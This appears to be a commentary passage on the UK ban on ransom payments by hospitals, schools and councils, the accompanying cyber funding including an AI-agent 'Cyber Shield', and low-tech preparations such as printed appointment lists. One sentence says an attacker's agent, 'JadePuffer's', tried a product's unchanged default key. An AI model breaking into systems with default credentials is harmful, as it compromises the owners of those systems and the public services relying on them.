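The British government's ban on ransom payments applies to hospitals, schools and councils, but the £90 million it announced alongside the ban will help small and medium-sized businesses use the NCSC's services. The government has also allocated £154 million to national cyber defences, including £60 million for a "Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents. It did not say in its announcement how much of this will reach the public bodies that can no longer pay. A fair ban would come with help for these bodies to restore their systems.

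Suppliers can protect customers who have no security staff by making safe settings the default. JadePuffer's agent tried a default key that many owners of one product never change. A newer version of the product requires each customer to set its own key, so even an administrator who has never heard of the problem is safer after upgrading.

Some useful preparations barely involve computers. The Institute for Security and Technology is running a project until 10 December 2026, the *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, to find ways to protect poorly funded services on which lives depend. It expects many of the answers to come from "non-cyber-oriented approaches". For example, a hospital that prints the next day's appointments every evening would not have to send surgeons to look for their patients when its computers go down, as happened in Ireland.
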